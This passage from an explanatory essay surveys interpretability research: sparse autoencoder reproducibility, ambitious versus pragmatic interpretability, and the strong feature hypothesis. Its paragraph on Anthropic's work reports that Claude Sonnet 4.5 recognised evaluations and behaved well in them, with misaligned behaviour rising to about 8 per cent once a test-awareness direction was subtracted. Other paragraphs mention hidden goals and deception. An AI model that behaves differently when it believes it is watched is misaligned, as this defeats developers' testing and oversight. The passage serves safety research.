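Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead of the seed. They compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. They matched each feature one-to-one with a feature in the reference, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted a feature as recovered if both methods gave the same match and both overlaps exceeded 0.7. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B.

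| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, recovered | ReLU, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 47% |

Approximation quality hardly changed over the same range. An autoencoder trained on a hundredth of the data can therefore approximate almost as well while having almost none of the same features by the strict criterion.

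Agreement on a partner does not by itself show that two directions respond to similar text. In one pair with moderate overlap, the first direction responded to medical topics such as cancer, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with high overlap, both responded to comparative words such as "more" followed by "than".

The experiment does not include a second reference with 500 million tokens and a different seed, so the highest achievable percentage is unclear. Some of the agreement may also come from a shared starting point, because in two of the three example pairs, both members have the same position in their lists. This would be very unlikely if the two runs had started from unrelated random values.

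Ghosh and colleagues also prove that with enough data the two autoencoders will agree, provided that the best dictionary is unique and training finds it. The theorem does not establish whether real activations have a unique best dictionary. Ghosh and colleagues recommend using less data when only overall performance matters, and checking that a feature is reproducible before studying it as a scientific object.

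### The case for complete understanding

Researchers can use an incomplete list of features to show that a model has a feature for deception, but not to show that it has none, which is the main reason to want a complete list. Elhage and colleagues suggested that researchers might one day check all of a model's features for dangerous ones. Olah (2023), in an informal note on the field's future goals, presented the work on superposition as the foundation for such plans. The evidence for these plans is that sparse autoencoders worked on a large commercial model and found many features that people can recognise.

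Complete understanding can also mean knowing how the network computes its outputs, which takes more than a list of its features. Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, defends this goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that researchers often can't tell from behaviour alone which hypothesis is right, for example about whether a model is secretly working against its developers. He compares behavioural tests to finding a software bug by printing out a few values at a time, and understanding the mechanism to using a proper debugger. He also expects future models to differ greatly from current ones, and argues that researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

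Gao points to progress on circuits. In 2022, researchers used a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain how a small language model chooses between two names. In newer models, trained so that most of their weights are zero, about half a dozen channels and neurons can explain a behaviour of roughly similar complexity. The two results come from different models, and the newer ones were trained to be readable. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the approach "a very ambitious bet" and says there is a long way to go before it explains the most powerful models.

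He also proposes a demanding test of whether researchers understand a model's features. They would write a description of each feature, predict its activations from the description alone, and replace the real activations in the model with the predictions. If the descriptions were complete, the model would perform as well as before. According to Gao, existing methods score zero on the strongest such tests, so researchers must use weaker ones. He regards this as a sign that the field has good ways to measure progress, though it also shows that the goal is far away.

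One reply to the essay argues that the goal is impossible because a large model contains far more detail than a person can remember. Looking up only the details relevant to each question would not help, because researchers would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that changes the answer. The reply adds that if researchers settle for answers that are only more reliable, their aim is no longer very different from the pragmatic one.

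### Understanding enough for a task

Google DeepMind's team gave up on complete understanding as its main goal in 2025. In a talk on 1 December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that the team would instead test its methods on concrete safety-related tasks. The team was disappointed with progress towards complete understanding, including its own. Besides the approximation error, Nanda mentions that features can be spread across several layers, and that networks often compensate when researchers switch off a component, which makes such experiments hard to interpret. Models also increasingly work through long chains of text and use outside tools, so explaining a single pass through the network covers only part of their behaviour.

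The team's own experience with sparse autoencoders was decisive. It had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between approximation error and the number of active directions, and felt that this had taught it little about whether the autoencoders were useful. It learned more by testing specific predictions. It had expected a classifier built from a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. Using autoencoders to remove dangerous knowledge from a model also gave poor results. Autoencoders were more useful for finding things that nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model.

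The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them for that reason. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction that represents awareness of being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They obtained the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this method.

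This fits the theory of feature recovery. Finding all the directions in a layer from activations alone is hard, but someone who knows which feature to look for can compare inputs with and without it. Superposition does little harm here, because one usable direction is enough. However, the method can't find a problem that nobody suspects, and changing a direction can have side effects. Google DeepMind considers it a core difficulty to confirm that such a change removes the model's awareness of being tested and doesn't alter its behaviour in some other way.

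The team calls attempts at complete understanding one bet among several, but thinks that they too should be judged by their results on tasks. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to this standard. It argues that studying a model's internals takes extra work, and that on any given task the result has to compete with simpler methods that ignore the internals. Only research that wins these comparisons then survives, even if other research would have led to more understanding.

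A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes a similar objection. The commenter argues that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful, and that a rule requiring research to prove useful within ten years might have excluded both. Another commenter answers that most progress comes from small practical steps. The disagreement is partly about time, because Google DeepMind gives considerable weight to the possibility that AI systems with general human-level abilities will arrive within two to five years, and wants results before then.

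### Explanations that nobody has to read

The Alignment Research Center wants explanations that an algorithm can use, for example to estimate how often a network fails, even if people can't read them. This avoids several of the difficulties above. The explanation doesn't need a unique list of features, so it wouldn't matter if two autoencoders produced different lists, and its parts don't need short descriptions in words.

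In return, people would have to trust an explanation they can't check by reading it, so they would need some other reason to believe the algorithm's estimates, such as a proof or a long record of accurate predictions. The approach also depends on the no-coincidence conjecture or something like it, so it currently has less experimental support than either of the other two approaches.

### Computation without features

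A complete list of features would describe the whole network only if everything important that the network computes appears as a direction, and each direction has a meaning that people can understand on its own. These two assumptions form the strong feature hypothesis. Good evidence, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature, supports the weaker claim that networks represent many things as directions. But however many such examples researchers find, other parts of the computation could still work differently.

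One reason for doubt is that a system can act on knowledge it does not represent anywhere. A chess program may search millions of continuations and reject a move because it scored badly. The program stores the score but does not represent the reason, such as "this leaves the king exposed". Similarly, an ant colony can find a short path to food although no ant has a map. If a language model's tendency to deceive arose in this way from many small behaviors, there might be no "deception" direction, and a list of all the model's features could look harmless.

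Some computation without features also seems unavoidable. If a network recognises Arabic text with an "Arabic" feature, something must compute that feature. Simpler features, such as particular letters, can explain part of that computation, but the explanation must eventually reach operations that produce the right result without any simpler features.

The second assumption can fail even if the first is true. When someone adds 47 and 38 on paper, they carry a 1 from the units to the tens. A network might use a direction for the carried digit, but this direction would make sense only as a step in the addition, so the description test could easily fail to reveal its purpose. It is also unclear what counts as one meaning. "Dog" could be a single feature or a combination of all the breeds, and the better description may depend on how the network uses it.

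A defender of the strong hypothesis can answer that a language model can do less hidden searching than a chess program, because it has a fixed number of layers and can't examine millions of continuations while producing one token. It can do much more over many tokens, but then some of its intermediate steps appear as text. This makes the chess example less worrying, but the layers could still contain a large collection of habits.

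The experiments do not show whether the strong hypothesis is true. If it were false, autoencoders should leave part of the activations unexplained and find different directions each time they are trained. But the same would happen if it were true and the autoencoders were too small or badly trained. More direct evidence against the hypothesis would be a structure that clearly plays a part in a computation and that separate directions describe badly. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, so a day's position needs two dimensions. One can keep the hypothesis by counting the circle as a single two-dimensional feature, but each such extension makes it harder to say what would disprove it.
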